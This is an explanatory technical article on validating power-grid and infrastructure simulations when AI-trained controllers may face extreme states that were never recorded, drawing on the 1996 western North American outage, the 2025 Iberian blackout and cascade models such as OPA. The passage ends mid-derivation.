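# Validating simulations of AI-controlled infrastructure when extreme states have never been recorded

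## What is being simulated, and why is there nothing to check it against?

An infrastructure simulation is a computer program that calculates how a network such as a power grid, gas system or water system would respond to a disturbance. Planners run simulations before they approve a new power station, close an old one or change the rules for connected equipment, because they cannot deliberately disrupt the real network to see what happens. They often want to know whether a disturbance would stay local or spread. Some infrastructure equipment now runs on control software that engineers trained rather than programmed with explicit rules, and they have hardly any measurements of how this software behaves in the conditions where failures spread.

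### Inside the program

The core of a grid simulation is the physical network: lines, transformers, power stations, batteries and customers, with equations for the power that flows between them. Hu, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Assimilation-Assisted Reinforcement Learning for Power Grid Control under Load Uncertainty*, use a simple version that shows the mechanics. The power entering the network must equal the power leaving it, and the flow on a line from substation $i$ to substation $j$ is approximately

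$$F = b\,(\theta_i - \theta_j)$$

where $b$ is a property of the line (its susceptance) and $\theta$ is the phase angle of the voltage, roughly the timing of the alternating wave, at each end. Dividing the size of the flow by the line's thermal limit gives its loading ratio. Above 1, the line is overloaded.

Protection devices, controllers and human operators also act on this network. Protection devices disconnect a line or a generator when its current, voltage or frequency stays outside set limits for a set time. Controllers make continuous adjustments, such as raising a power station's output when the grid's frequency falls. Human operators work more slowly. They reschedule generators, reconnect lines and, as a last resort, cut off customers. Modellers usually represent the operators with a few rules, or leave them out if the event would be over in seconds.

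A cascade is a sequence of failures in which each failure makes further ones more likely. Suppose three identical parallel lines, each with a limit of 100 MW, carry 240 MW between two cities. Each carries 80 MW, a loading ratio of 0.8. If a storm disconnects one line, the other two carry 120 MW each. Unless someone reduces the flow in time, protection disconnects one of them, and then the last line is overloaded with 240 MW and disconnects too, even though every device has worked as intended. The program reproduces this in a loop. It solves for the flows, compares each device with its limits, applies any disconnections and control actions, moves the clock forward and repeats.

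Cascades can also spread through voltage. A plant can hold voltage down by absorbing reactive power, the part of the power in an alternating-current system that flows back and forth without delivering net energy. If voltage climbs too far, protection disconnects the plant, the absorption stops, voltage climbs further, and the next plant reaches its limit. The equation above cannot represent this because it relies on an approximation that leaves out reactive power and the size of the voltage. To study overvoltage, planners need either a phasor model, which simplifies grid dynamics but still tracks voltage, or an electromagnetic transient (EMT) model, which follows the waveform itself.

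### Learned controllers and where they run today

A learned controller is control software whose behaviour comes from training on data or in simulation, not from rules an engineer wrote. The usual method is reinforcement learning, in which the software tries actions, receives a numerical reward for the results, and a training algorithm adjusts it to make better-rewarded actions more likely. This produces a policy, a function from measurements to actions, which is often a neural network. An engineer who has a conventional controller's settings can usually work out how it will respond to an unusual voltage. A neural network produces an output for any input, but training has not tested whether that output is sensible when the input is off-distribution, meaning outside the range of situations in training.

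The most substantial cases of direct control by AI are in process plants, and the main source for them is Yokogawa, the automation company that sells the controllers. Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine* describes a distillation column at an ENEOS Materials chemical plant in Yokkaichi, Japan. Operators had worked two of its valves by hand because conventional automation could not manage them. A learned controller ran the valves for 35 days in early 2022. Yokogawa (2023) announced that the plant had formally adopted the software after a field test of almost a year. Yokogawa (2025) reported that several learned agents directly control acid gas removal at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia, and that the process now uses 10% to 15% less steam and amine (the solvent that captures the gases) and about 5% less electricity. A detailed evaluation was still under way.

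These accounts include statements from plant staff at Yokkaichi and an Aramco executive, so there is little reason to doubt that the controllers run. The performance figures come from the vendor and cover efficiency and stability in normal production. Yokogawa defines this type of software as able to handle, "to a certain extent", situations it has not encountered before. The published figures don't measure that extent, which a planner would want to know.

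Researchers have documented smaller deployments in more detail. *Comparative Field Deployment of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control* (2025) covers one occupied house, where a learned controller set a heat pump's thermostat for a month. The controller saved 20.9% of heating energy compared with a constant setting (95% confidence interval 2.6% to 38.3%). *Real scale demonstration of digital twins based aeration control* describes autonomous control of aeration at a full-scale wastewater plant and notes that such demonstrations are rare.

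*The Challenges of Using Reinforcement Learning for Controlling Industrial Energy Systems* (2026) reports the most instructive of these field tests for a modeller. Over 90 simulated days, a learned controller ran an industrial energy system for 7.2 cents per kilowatt-hour, compared with 8.8 for a rule-based one. Over three days on the real system, the learned controller cost 8.6 cents and the rule-based one 8.3, and the learned controller also strayed further from the required supply. Three days is too short to rank the two controllers, but the learned controller's advantage did not carry over even to a routine trial, although the researchers had tuned the simulator by adjusting its parameters to match known data.

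Power grids mostly use machine learning to advise operators. *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), from ERCOT, which operates most of the Texas grid, describes machine learning in real-time operations as a source of recommendations for staff. Larson's *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden* (2026) reports that the US Department of Energy is funding more tools to manage grid operations and support operators. Nine security agencies from seven countries wrote CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which covers AI in the systems that run physical processes. It describes some local controllers that already run small trained models for tasks such as load balancing or holding a known safe state. Most of its other plant-level examples are monitoring, maintenance forecasts and advice to operators, and it tells owners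 to limit active control by AI without a human in the loop. In September 2026, Georgia Tech's *GT Cybersecurity Expert Helping to Chart the Future of AI* (2026) still described AI systems that modify grid operations as a future possibility.

Learned controllers that run a whole transmission grid have so far been confined to research simulators. Hu and colleagues trained theirs on a simplified network derived from a standard test case. Malik (2026), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation*, writes that real deployment "remains limited", and the paper's experiments suggest why. On a small test grid, a plain learned controller lasted an average of 164 out of 200 time steps in normal conditions, but failed within 50 when Malik forced a transmission line out of service. A different design lasted the full run. In it, a learned policy proposed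 broad actions, and a "shield" simulated each one a short way ahead and blocked any that would break the grid's limits. But the shield relies on its own simulation, and somebody still has to show that this simulation is accurate in the state where the shield has to act. *Reinforcement Learning for Power-Flow Network Analysis* (2026) also lists "rare but critical contingencies" among the obstacles to practical use.

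### What checking a simulation means

Engineers distinguish verification from validation. Verification is checking that a program correctly solves the equations it was meant to solve. For the three parallel lines, that means doing the arithmetic by hand and confirming that the program also gets 120 MW. Validation is checking a model's output against measurements of the real system, which here means reading the meters on the two surviving lines. North American grid standards use "model verification" differently, for a parameter check that compares a model's settings with those of the installed equipment. A model can have the right settings and solve its equations perfectly but still be wrong because the equations omit something that matters.

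A model is validated only for the range of conditions in which someone has compared it with measurements, called the validation domain. The application domain is the range in which planners will use its predictions. If the application domain lies inside the validation domain, past agreement with measurements is decent evidence for the predictions. Otherwise, planners are extrapolating and need some other reason to believe the result.

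Credibility is how far the evidence justifies relying on a model for a particular decision. The same battery model might be credible for planning tomorrow's charging but not for judging whether a region would survive an overvoltage.

### An invented example: forty battery plants

This example is invented and goes beyond any of the deployments above. A region's grid has forty battery plants of 100 MW each, all running the same learned controller. Their operating records (measurements and event logs from real operation) cover voltages from 0.95 to 1.05 times nominal, the voltage the grid is designed for. The region can survive a sudden loss of 2,500 MW. One evening, while every plant is discharging at full power, a disturbance pushes the voltage to 1.15 times nominal. A simulation would have to predict what happens next without any operating records at that voltage to check it against.

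The forty plants supply 4,000 MW, so the region survives if up to twenty-five of them drop out but is in trouble if a twenty-sixth does. At a voltage of 1.15, the controllers might absorb reactive power and pull the voltage back down, cut output to zero, or swing between the two and make matters worse. The records can't show which, because three controllers that differ in this way at 1.15 could behave identically across the recorded range of 0.95 to 1.05. A voltage of 1.15 is as far above the top of that range as the range is wide.

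The shared controller makes a large simultaneous loss much more likely. If each plant had an independent 10% chance of dropping out, the chance of losing twenty-six or more would be less than one in a million billion. If all forty run one policy and measure the same voltage, they may all drop out together, and that chance rises to 10%. For a real fleet, it would be somewhere in between, because voltage differs from site to site. Engineers call it a common-mode failure when many units fail together because they share a design, a setting or, as here, a trained policy.

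### Why the record is empty

Much of the gap exists because operators keep the system away from extreme states, meaning conditions outside everything in its operating record. The better they control the system, the narrower that record becomes. At Yokkaichi, the learned controller holds the column's liquid level within 5% of its target, and the staff would like 2%. If they achieve that, they will have even less data about what the controller does when the level is badly wrong. Training can be narrow in the same way. In *Wide-Area Feedback Control for Renewables-Heavy Power Systems* (2025), a learned grid controller began each training run from a state at most 5% away from steady values. The simulated grid could drift further during a run, but no run started from a serious disturbance. In their guidance, CISA and its partner agencies name safety-related edge cases as hard to capture in industrial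 datasets.

Large cascades are also rare, and each takes its own path. Hu and colleagues built their simulator from a test network with 59 lines. There are about 600 million possible sequences in which five of those lines fail one after another, even before counting differences in generators, demand or weather. Physics rules out most of these sequences or makes them very unlikely, but a model that reproduces one real cascade has still been tested against only one path.

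The age of the records also limits their use. Measurements from an overvoltage ten years ago can still provide a good deal of information about transformers and lines, whose physics has not changed, but none about a controller that did not exist then. As a result, there is often good data on the physical network but almost none on the newest software attached to it.

Retraining a controller can make even recent data out of date. After the 35-day run at Yokkaichi, the plant shut down for maintenance, and in April 2022 it started up with a new version of the controller. Staff have since been working on another. The data from those 35 days therefore describe a policy that no longer runs. Conventional controllers are updated too, but an engineer can often list the changed settings and argue that the old measurements still hold for the rest. Retraining a neural network can alter its response anywhere,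 including in states that nobody examined before or after. Even if the policy stays fixed, the process around it can change, so that the controller starts to receive data that its training did not represent. CISA calls this model drift.

These causes need different remedies. If the owners deliberately took one of the forty plants to 1.15, they would learn how one plant behaves under one version of the policy, but not how forty plants affect one another through a shared grid. They would also have to repeat the test after the next retraining.

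### Why most of the evidence comes from electricity

Power grids provide the best evidence for judging such simulations. When a large power station fails, generators across the connected grid respond within seconds, so engineers can use every sizeable disturbance to test a model of the grid. Grid companies record these events with synchronised instruments, and investigators publish reports on the serious ones. Engineers have repeatedly compared their models with the recordings, including those of blackouts. Gas and water networks have much less public evidence.

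But a grid failure can also disrupt other systems that the grid depends on. Gas-fired power stations need pipeline pressure, and some of the compressors that maintain it run on electricity. Water pumps need power, and many power stations need cooling water. Grid operators reach remote substations over telecoms networks, whose backup batteries run down some hours after the power goes out. Failures can spread through each of these links and can loop back to the grid, as in Texas in February 2021, when utilities cut power to gas facilities that were supplying power stations.

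Coupling also makes the simulation harder to build and to check. One program has to handle both grid events that take seconds and gas shortages that take hours. Different companies own the networks, each with its own models and records, and measurements covering several networks under severe stress at the same time are even scarcer. For the forty battery plants, coupling adds extreme states unrelated to voltage. If the controllers rely on signals from a telecoms network that have never failed during training or operation, an outage there would put all forty plants off-distribution at once, even with the grid voltage at exactly 1.00.

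## How have grid models fared in disturbances nobody had seen before?

Disturbances occasionally push a power grid outside the conditions for which planners validated their models, while instruments are recording. Three such cases are well documented: the breakup of the western North American grid in 1996, a series of unexpected losses of solar, wind and battery power in North America since 2016, and the blackout of Spain and Portugal in 2025. These cases help show how models go wrong, but they are poor evidence of how often, because investigators rarely write reports about days when the model was right.

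### Western North America, August 1996

On 10 August 1996, the grid of western North America broke apart into four islands. The outage interrupted 30,390 MW of demand and affected 7.49 million customers. Kosterev, Taylor and Mittelstadt tried to reproduce the event in *Model Validation for the August 10, 1996 WSCC System Outage* (1999). They worked at the Bonneville Power Administration, a federal agency that runs much of the transmission in the Pacific Northwest. WSCC was the council that coordinated the region's utilities.

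The Northwest was sending a lot of power south that afternoon. At 15:42:37, a 500-kilovolt (kV) line carrying 1,300 MW sagged close to a tree, flashed over and disconnected. Its flow moved to other lines and loaded some of them to 115% of their thermal ratings. Two of these failed about five minutes later, one through a faulty relay and the other by sagging into a tree. At almost the same moment, thirteen generators at the McNary power plant began to disconnect one after another because their protection malfunctioned. Power began swinging between distant parts of the grid about once every four seconds. The swings grew, and 75 seconds after the first McNary generator disconnected, the main lines between Oregon and California did too.

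The damping ratio, $\zeta$, determines whether such swings die out. Each swing is roughly $e^{-2\pi\zeta}$ times the size of the one before, so swings shrink when $\zeta$ is positive and grow when it is negative. When Kosterev and colleagues simulated the day's sequence of outages in the utilities' standard model, they got stable, well-damped swings, so a planner who had run this case in advance would have concluded that the grid would settle down. The model also missed the gradual fall in voltage, and its dip in frequency was only 60% as deep as the real one.

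The engineers made five changes before the simulation matched the recordings:

1. They replaced a simplified model of the direct-current link between Oregon and southern California with a detailed one. In the standard model, the link carried constant power. On the day, falling voltage pushed some of its converters to their limits, a control function shifted the regulation of current from one end to the other, and the link's power began to swing too.
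2. They added automatic generation control, which raises output at selected plants after a loss of generation. Engineers usually leave it out of simulations this short. Here it had increased the flow on lines that were already under stress.
3. They removed a response from the large steam plants. The standard model had these plants raising output as soon as frequency fell, but depending on how its operators run it, a real steam plant may take minutes to respond.
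4. They added the voltage controls of power plants on and near the lower Columbia River, including the limiters that cap a generator's reactive power.
5. They changed the customers' demand from a simple formula to a mixture that included electric motors, because air conditioners and irrigation made up much of the demand that day.

Four of the five changes concerned controls. Three added missing controls or replaced oversimplified ones, and the fourth removed a control response that the real plants did not give. None of the five corrected the equations for the lines and transformers.

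The table compares the recorded swings with those of the modified model.

| Stage | Recorded frequency and damping | Modified model |
|---|---|---|
| Start of the swings | 0.266 Hz, about 0% | 0.247 Hz, 0% |
| After plants raised their output | 0.242 Hz, −2.66% | 0.237 Hz, −2.62% |
| Just before the grid separated | 0.217 Hz, −7.62% | 0.208 Hz, −6.35% |

By the last stage, each real swing was about 60% larger than the one before, compared with about 50% in the modified model. That is a good match, especially since the swings shrank in the standard model.

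But the engineers had entered the outages by hand, so the model did not have to predict that the McNary generators would disconnect. They also treated the cascade that followed the separation of the Oregon–California lines as outside their scope, so they compared even the improved model only with the swings that set off the cascade.

The event was also less surprising than it seems from the standard model. *Grid of the Future White Paper on Review of Recent Reliability Issues* (Hauer and Dagle, 1999) found that the WSCC had received reports in earlier years of all the technical problems behind it. The council lost its "collective memory" of these problems as member utilities cut back their planning resources. Some of the knowledge needed to anticipate the grid's state that afternoon therefore already existed, even though the state itself was new.

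### Solar, wind and battery plants since 2016

The engineers in 1996 could at least repair their model afterwards. Engineers have often been unable to do the same for inverter-based resources, which are solar, wind and battery plants that connect to the grid through power electronics. When a nearby fault makes the voltage jump, an inverter's response depends mostly on its software, whereas a conventional generator's response depends largely on the physics of a heavy spinning machine.

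The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes the continent's grid reliability standards, reported in its alert *Essential Actions to Industry* (2025) that major events since 2016 have involved more than 15,000 MW of unexpected reductions in generation. Planning studies had not predicted these events. NERC's own later studies also failed to replicate how the grid and the plants had behaved, which it took as a sign of "systemic deficiencies" in how the industry models such plants.

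The alert gives no figures for how far the simulations missed, so their errors cannot be compared with those of 1996. It also does not separate errors caused by missing equations from those caused by wrong settings, although the remedies cover both. For missing equations, NERC wants plant owners to obtain reports that compare each model with the measured response of the actual product. NERC mentions plants that cut output because of a sudden jump in the voltage's phase angle or protection on the direct-current side of the inverter. A phasor model can easily leave out such protection, and the simulated plant would then stay connected when the real one drops out.

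NERC wants a parameter check to catch wrong settings. Owners are also supposed to track firmware updates, because an update can reset control settings to factory defaults. A model that was accurate when checked could then become wrong without anyone at the plant deciding to change anything.

The difference from 1996 may be in who understands the controls. Kosterev and coauthors thanked a Bonneville colleague for his expertise on the direct-current link. For an inverter plant, the manufacturer usually has that knowledge, and NERC found that many owners did not have even basic data about their own plants readily available. Owners had to reply to the alert, but they face no penalty under it for not carrying out the actions.

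### Spain and Portugal, April 2025

On 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost their entire electricity supply. Digital Substation, a trade site, puts the lost demand at 25,638 MW in Spain and 5,900 MW in Portugal. ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, set up a 49-member expert panel, which published its final report in March 2026. Two experts from unaffected grid operators led the panel, but Red Eléctrica, which operates the Spanish grid, also had a member on it. ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* (2026) describes the event as the first in continental Europe in which excessive voltage drove a cascade to a blackout.

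The conditions for it built up over the morning. Wind and solar plants, mostly in the south-west, were producing about 70% of Spain's power. Bialek (2026), in *The 2025 Iberian Blackout*, explains why their location mattered. Reactive power does not travel well over long distances, so plants have to control voltage locally, and few of the ten conventional stations supporting the voltage that day were in the south-west. Renewable plants in Spain did not adjust to the voltage. They ran at a fixed power factor, which means that the reactive power $Q$ they absorbed was always the same fraction of the real power $P$ they produced:

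$$Q = \kappa P$$

In the half hour before the collapse, the grid had two bouts of oscillation. Operators reconnected ten lines, reduced exports to France and switched off some reactors, which are large coils that absorb reactive power. The oscillations stopped, but these steps also raised the voltage. Each line now carried less power, and a lightly loaded line produces more reactive power than it absorbs.

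At 12:32:00 the voltage began to rise quickly. Over the next 48 seconds, large renewable plants cut their output by about 500 MW, and because they absorbed reactive power in fixed proportion to their output, they absorbed less of it too. Albustami and Taha (2025), in *The Iberian Blackout*, estimate this reduction in absorption at about 100 megavolt-amperes reactive (MVAr), using a power factor of 0.98 ($\kappa \approx 0.203$). Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*, a detailed account of the final report, adds that 208 MW of smaller wind and solar units also ramped down or disconnected for unknown reasons. Net demand on the local distribution grids rose by about 317 MW, partly because rooftop solar systems were disconnecting.

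At 12:32:57, protection equipment disconnected a transformer near Granada, cutting off 355 MW of generation. Those plants had been absorbing 165 MVAr of reactive power, so the voltage rose further. Nineteen seconds later, another 727 MW disconnected near Badajoz, followed within two seconds by 928 MW across five provinces. With each loss, less reactive power was absorbed, which pushed the next plants towards their limits. At 12:33:19, the generators in Spain and Portugal began to fall out of step with the rest of Europe, and two seconds later the alternating-current lines to France disconnected. Automatic schemes cut off customers as designed, but these schemes are meant to correct low frequency. Cutting demand reduces the load on the lines, which can raise the voltage even more.

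When the Granada transformer disconnected, the voltage on its 400 kV side was only 417.9 kV. This is 1.045 times nominal and inside the usual European range of 380 to 420 kV. The extreme value was on the 220 kV side, where the transformer's fixed tap setting made the voltage proportionally higher. Many grid models simplify or leave out this part of the system. A planner who checked only the 400 kV side would have placed this state inside the model's validation domain.

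#### What the panel could simulate

The panel had trouble reproducing the first part of the event. The voltage at Granada rose by 16 to 17 kV in about a minute, but according to Albustami and Taha, the panel's static models reproduced only 3 to 4 kV of this. Some mismatch is expected, because a static model calculates a series of settled states and leaves out the movement between them, but these models reproduced at most a quarter of the rise.

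Power Magazine also reports that, in the panel's simulations, larger reserves of reactive power could have prevented the cascade, but more inertia (the steadying effect of heavy rotating machines) would not have kept Spain and Portugal synchronized with the rest of Europe. Larger reserves would almost certainly have helped, since absorbing more reactive power lowers the voltage, but the amount needed is much less certain if the models cannot account for most of the voltage rise. The inertia result is probably less affected by this problem, because it concerns what happened after the plants disconnected.

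Albustami and Taha's simulation shows how much a few kilovolts can matter. They reproduced the blackout's mechanism on a test grid with 2,000 buses (connection points), but not its details. The voltage rose more slowly than in Spain, a plant representing Seville disconnected before the one representing Granada, the link to the rest of the system was too strong, and the cascade ran too fast. They also varied how close the most exposed plant started to its disconnection limit. With a margin of 1% of nominal voltage, the first plant disconnected after 15 seconds, and with a margin of 3%, after 42 seconds. At 4%, no plant disconnected while the voltage was rising, although a growing oscillation later brought the system down. On a 400 kV grid, 3% is 12 kV, about the size of the rise missing from the panel's static models. The comparison is only rough because the two grids differ, but it suggests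 that an error of that size could completely change the predicted course of a cascade.

Some of the mismatch may come from missing data. WattClarity's *Final Report released 'Grid Incident in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025'* (2026) quotes the panel as saying that the owners of some plants had no fault recordings, so the panel could not identify why those plants disconnected before the blackout. The panel also said that many events happened so close together that poorly synchronised clocks left their order uncertain, and that the list of disconnections may be incomplete. Modern Power Systems' *Six months after the Iberian blackout* reports that the panel got its data from Portugal and France on time but had serious difficulties getting data from several Spanish distribution companies and generators.

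These gaps let interested parties explain the event differently. In *Presentación informe OS incidente 28 de abril*, the grid operator Red Eléctrica presents simulations in which the cascade does not happen if the plants required to control voltage follow the rules. Strategic Energy reports on a study for the Spanish utilities' association that attributes the event to too little capacity to absorb reactive power and to Red Eléctrica's management of the grid. Both explanations could be partly right, since the panel found many interacting causes, including reactors that operators could not switch back on in time and weak voltage control by conventional plants.

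In a set of voluntary recommendations, the panel called for grid operators to share dynamic models across the continent, as part of a wider effort to control oscillations. It also called for a standard procedure for saving a common snapshot of the grid model immediately after a major event, and a permanent data-sharing arrangement so that investigators don't have to negotiate for data each time. To fill gaps in the models themselves, it recommended that grid operators check plants' protection settings against the requirements and work with manufacturers to study how small solar systems behave at high voltage.

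As in 1996, there had been warnings. EPRI's *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026) describes persistent overvoltage in Spain in earlier years, with frequent disconnections of plants and customers. The Spanish utilities Iberdrola and Endesa paid for the review, and both have an interest in showing that the grid already had a problem. Still, if plants had been disconnecting at high voltage for years, each disconnection was a chance to test a model on a small scale. The panel now wants grid operators to investigate such disconnections routinely.

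### Why reproducing an event is weaker than predicting it

Once engineers know how an event turned out, they can keep changing a model until it matches the recording, but different models can match for different reasons. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a grid has a damping ratio of 5% before the plants' controls and the customers' motors reduce it. The recorded damping was −7%, so together they took away 12 points. In model A, the controls account for 10 points and the motors for 2. In model B, the controls account for 2 and the motors for 10. Both match the recording exactly. If a planner then simulates a cool night with no air conditioning, when the motors' effect disappears, model A gives $5 - 10 = -5\%$ and the swings grow, while model B gives $5 - 2 = 3\%$ and they die out.

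Kosterev and colleagues were in a similar position after their first four changes. Their simulation still had too much damping, and they then altered the loads "to improve the comparison". The new loads were realistic for a summer Saturday. But if some other control was also missing, the new loads may have made up for its absence, and the model would be wrong on a day with different demand.

The 1996 study is much better than curve fitting. The engineers had independent reasons for changing the controls in the model. For example, they knew which plants had been on automatic generation control. The steam-plant change alone brought the simulated frequency dip very close to the recorded one. The final model also matched voltages, power flows and the timing of the swings at several places at once, which would be hard to achieve by adjusting one or two numbers. But all of these recordings came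 from the same few minutes, and the paper does not test the modified model on a second event. The utilities still adopted the changes on an interim basis in studies of how much power their lines could safely carry.

Bayes' rule shows how much a match should count:

$$\text{odds after the match} = \text{odds before} \times \frac{P(\text{match} \mid \text{model right})}{P(\text{match} \mid \text{model wrong})}$$

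Here "right" means accurate enough for the decision at hand, and this example assumes that a right model always matches. If engineers could tune eight out of ten wrong models to match a known event, a match would multiply the odds that a model is right by only 1.25. If only one wrong model in ten would match an event its builders had never seen, a match would multiply those odds by 10. These figures are also invented, and nobody has good estimates of the real ones. But tuning always makes it easier for a wrong model to match, so it makes a match weaker evidence that the model is right.

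To get the stronger kind of evidence, engineers would have to commit to the model, its settings and the acceptable error before they see the recordings. Since they can't schedule a blackout, a practical substitute is to tune the model on one disturbance and test it on another. The panel's proposed snapshots would help because they would preserve the model and the state of the grid before anyone made adjustments.

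Simulations of what might have happened instead are even harder to check. Red Eléctrica claims that compliant generators would have stopped the Spanish cascade. Because that scenario never happened, the claim's credibility has to come from how well the same model performs in other cases.

Even a successful prediction extends a model's validation domain only to conditions like those of the event. Voltage fell in 1996 and rose in 2025, and different limits and protection devices act in the two cases. Correctly predicting the 1996 event would therefore have given little reason to trust a model on the 2025 one.

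### How far this carries over to learned controllers

None of these investigations reports that a learned controller played a part. The controls were conventional, and in Spain some of the trouble arose because people had to switch reactors by hand. The case for applying these lessons to learned controllers therefore rests on an analogy that no one has yet tested on a real grid disturbance.

In all three cases, the models were wrong largely about how controls and protection behaved in conditions where nobody had compared them with measurements. A learned controller would belong to that same part of the model, so the analogy is fairly strong on this point. In 1996, engineers who understood the direct-current link could write down what its controls did and add them to the simulation. A learned controller could make this kind of repair harder, because a neural network has no comparable list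 of functions to write down.

In other respects a learned controller might be easier to model. A trained policy is a file, so if the vendor provides it, planners can run it in the simulation instead of an approximation. They would still need accurate measurements to feed it, an accurate model of the equipment around it, and a model of everything else that can disconnect the plant. At Granada, protection disconnected a transformer, which even an exact copy of the plants' controllers would not have predicted.

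## How much can existing records prove?

Grid companies log thousands of small failures for every blackout that gets a full investigation. A modeller who has no measurements of an extreme state can still check a simulation against that log. *Obtaining Statistics of Cascading Line Outages Spreading in an Electric Transmission Network* (Dobson, Carreras and colleagues, 2016) analyses 14 years of one North American utility's log, which contained 10,942 automatic line outages. It counts a new cascade whenever an outage follows a gap of an hour or more. This gives 6,687 cascades, 84% of which stopped with the first outages.

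The record is much thinner for large events. *North American blackout time series statistics and implications for blackout risk* (Carreras, Newman and Dobson, 2016) uses the reports that companies had to file after serious blackouts between 1984 and 2006, including 185 for the western grid. Companies file these reports in a hurry, so the researchers used other sources to correct the sizes of four of the largest western blackouts. No blackout in the data took down a whole interconnection (a large synchronised grid such as the western one). Nobody knows whether such a blackout is extremely unlikely or just hasn't happened yet.

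### Five checks on a cascade model

*Benchmarking and Validation of Cascading Failure Analysis Tools* (2016), by Bialek, Ciapessoni, Cirio and other members of a working group at the engineering society IEEE, describes five ways to check a cascade model. Modellers can examine its assumptions, compare its output with real data, compare it with other tools, confirm that repeated runs lead to similar conclusions, and vary the inputs to see which ones change the result.

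Planners can check whether a simulation's average result settles over repeated runs without any records of extreme states, though a settled average can still be wrong. Dai, Preece and Panteli (2022), in *Benefits and Challenges of Dynamic Modelling of Cascading Failures in Power Systems*, disconnected random pairs of lines in two synthetic grids and calculated the average demand lost. On the 200-bus grid, the average changed by only 0.4% between 1,000 and 2,000 runs. On the 2,000-bus grid, it was still rising after 2,000 runs, so a planner who stopped there would have taken too low a figure for the model's own estimate of the risk.

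Varying the inputs is more useful, because it shows which unknowns matter. In the invented example of forty battery plants, a planner could simulate each of the three possible responses at 1.15 times nominal voltage: absorbing reactive power, cutting output, or swinging between the two. If the region survives all three, the planner doesn't need to know which is right. If it collapses in any of them, the planner knows to find out how the plants would actually respond, but can't learn that from the simulation. This method also tests only the responses that somebody thought to include.

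Examining a model's assumptions works well for lines and transformers because engineers understand their physics. Bialek and colleagues consider it infeasible to examine every assumption for cascades, which involve too many mechanisms to model in detail. Each additional mechanism also requires an assumption about how the system reacts in rarely observed conditions, and that assumption is in dispute when the system has a learned controller.

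Planners cannot compare a simulation with real data for an extreme state that has never been recorded. They can still compare it with data from milder conditions, or compare statistics rather than single events. Bialek and colleagues think that requiring a simulation to reproduce a real cascade exactly is usually too strict, since a line that trips one day may hold the next under nearly the same conditions. They suggest comparing distributions, such as how often blackouts of each size occur.

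Researchers sometimes use "validation" more loosely. *Cascading Contingency Analysis of Modern Power Systems* (2026), for instance, describes a framework as "validated" on a standard 39-bus test grid. A run on a test grid can show that a program works and produces plausible cascades, but it doesn't by itself involve any comparison with measurements.

### The OPA model on the western grid

OPA is a blackout model named after Oak Ridge National Laboratory, the Power Systems Engineering Research Center and the University of Alaska, which developed it. Each simulated day, every line has a small probability $p_0$ of failing at random. The program then reschedules the generators and cuts off customers only where it must. Any line overloaded in the process fails with probability $p_1$, and the program repeats these steps until no more lines fail. Demand grows by about 2% a year, and after each blackout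 the program raises the limits of the lines involved, as engineers would.

Carreras, Reynolds-Barredo and colleagues (2019), in *Validating the OPA cascading blackout model on a 19402 bus transmission network*, compared OPA with the sizes of reported blackouts in the west and with 8,864 line outages that a single utility there logged over ten years. They had to assume that this utility was typical of the whole region.

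They started with a network of 1,553 buses, which was small enough to simulate 200,000 days, or almost 550 years. After some exploration they found parameters that reproduced the distribution of blackout sizes, the number of lines lost per blackout and the propagation rate $\lambda$ (the average number of new outages that follow from each outage in the previous round). For more detailed maps of the same grid they used a scaling rule, where $N$ is the number of lines:

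$$p_0 N = \text{constant}, \qquad p_1 N = \text{constant}$$

| Buses | Lines | Tree-like lines | $p_1$ from the rule | Match with the records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,553 | 2,114 | 11% | 3.0% | Good, after tuning |
| 2,504 | 3,345 | 19% | 1.9% | Good, with no further tuning |
| 19,402 | 22,113 | 56% | 0.28% | Poor |
| 19,402, repaired | 22,113 | 56% | 0.28%, or 0.028% for tree-like lines | Good, after tuning |

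The scaling rule worked on a network of 2,504 buses, but on one with 19,402 the comparison "fails fairly badly". Carreras and colleagues suspected the tree-like lines that branch off the main mesh and are the only route to the customers beyond them. They built three reduced networks, each with some of these branches collapsed into single points, and the match returned in all three. Their diagnosis is convincing because they changed the suspected cause without changing the scaling rule.

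Their repair is less convincing. Changing $p_0$ for the tree-like lines made little difference, so they divided $p_1$ by ten for those lines, and after 50 days of computation the full network matched the records too. They do give a reason for lowering $p_1$. When a tree-like line fails, it always cuts somebody off, which triggers an upgrade in OPA, so overloads there must cause failures less often if the whole network is to be upgraded evenly. But they chose the factor of ten to fit the data. They describe $p_1$ as a real but "poorly determined" physical parameter, which they adjusted within a reasonable range.

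The repaired model agrees with the same records that its builders used to repair it. The result on 2,504 buses is better evidence because they hadn't retuned anything, although the historical data were the same. The failure on the more detailed map may be the most useful result, since only the map's detail had changed and a planner who had stopped at 2,504 buses would have had no warning. The value of $p_1$ also falls from 3.0% to 0.28% between the smallest and the largest map. Adding more of an overloaded line's neighbours to a model doesn't change the real line's chance of failing, so $p_1$ must partly depend on the map's detail.

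### Why different models match the same statistics

A good match shows that a model produces about the right mix of small and large blackouts. This is hard to achieve because blackout sizes have a heavy tail, meaning that large blackouts are rare but much less rare than they would be under most standard distributions. In the western data, blackouts twice as large are only about half as frequent. Bialek and colleagues treat a match as a positive sign and a clear mismatch as more conclusive. A tool that can't reproduce the heavy tail at all isn't valid for long cascades.

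However, quite different models pass this test. In OPA itself, Carreras and colleagues found "multiple solutions" that fitted reasonably well on the small network. *Calibration of Cascading Failure Simulation Models for Power System Risk Assessment* (Gjorgiev, Li and Sansavini) reports that tuning the power flows at which lines disconnect brought another model into good agreement with the western blackout data. *Number and propagation of line outages in cascading events* (Dobson and Carreras, 2010) closely matches a utility's distribution of line outages with a branching process, a probability model that does not represent the network at all and in which each failure produces a random number of further failures.

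OPA also leaves out voltage, since it uses the simplified flow equation. The historical record includes the August 1996 blackout, in which falling voltage and growing power swings were central. OPA can match the statistics of that record even though it can't represent how the blackout happened.

The branching process helps explain why. Suppose each outage overloads $m$ other lines on average, and each overloaded line then fails with probability $q$. The propagation rate is

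$$\lambda = mq$$

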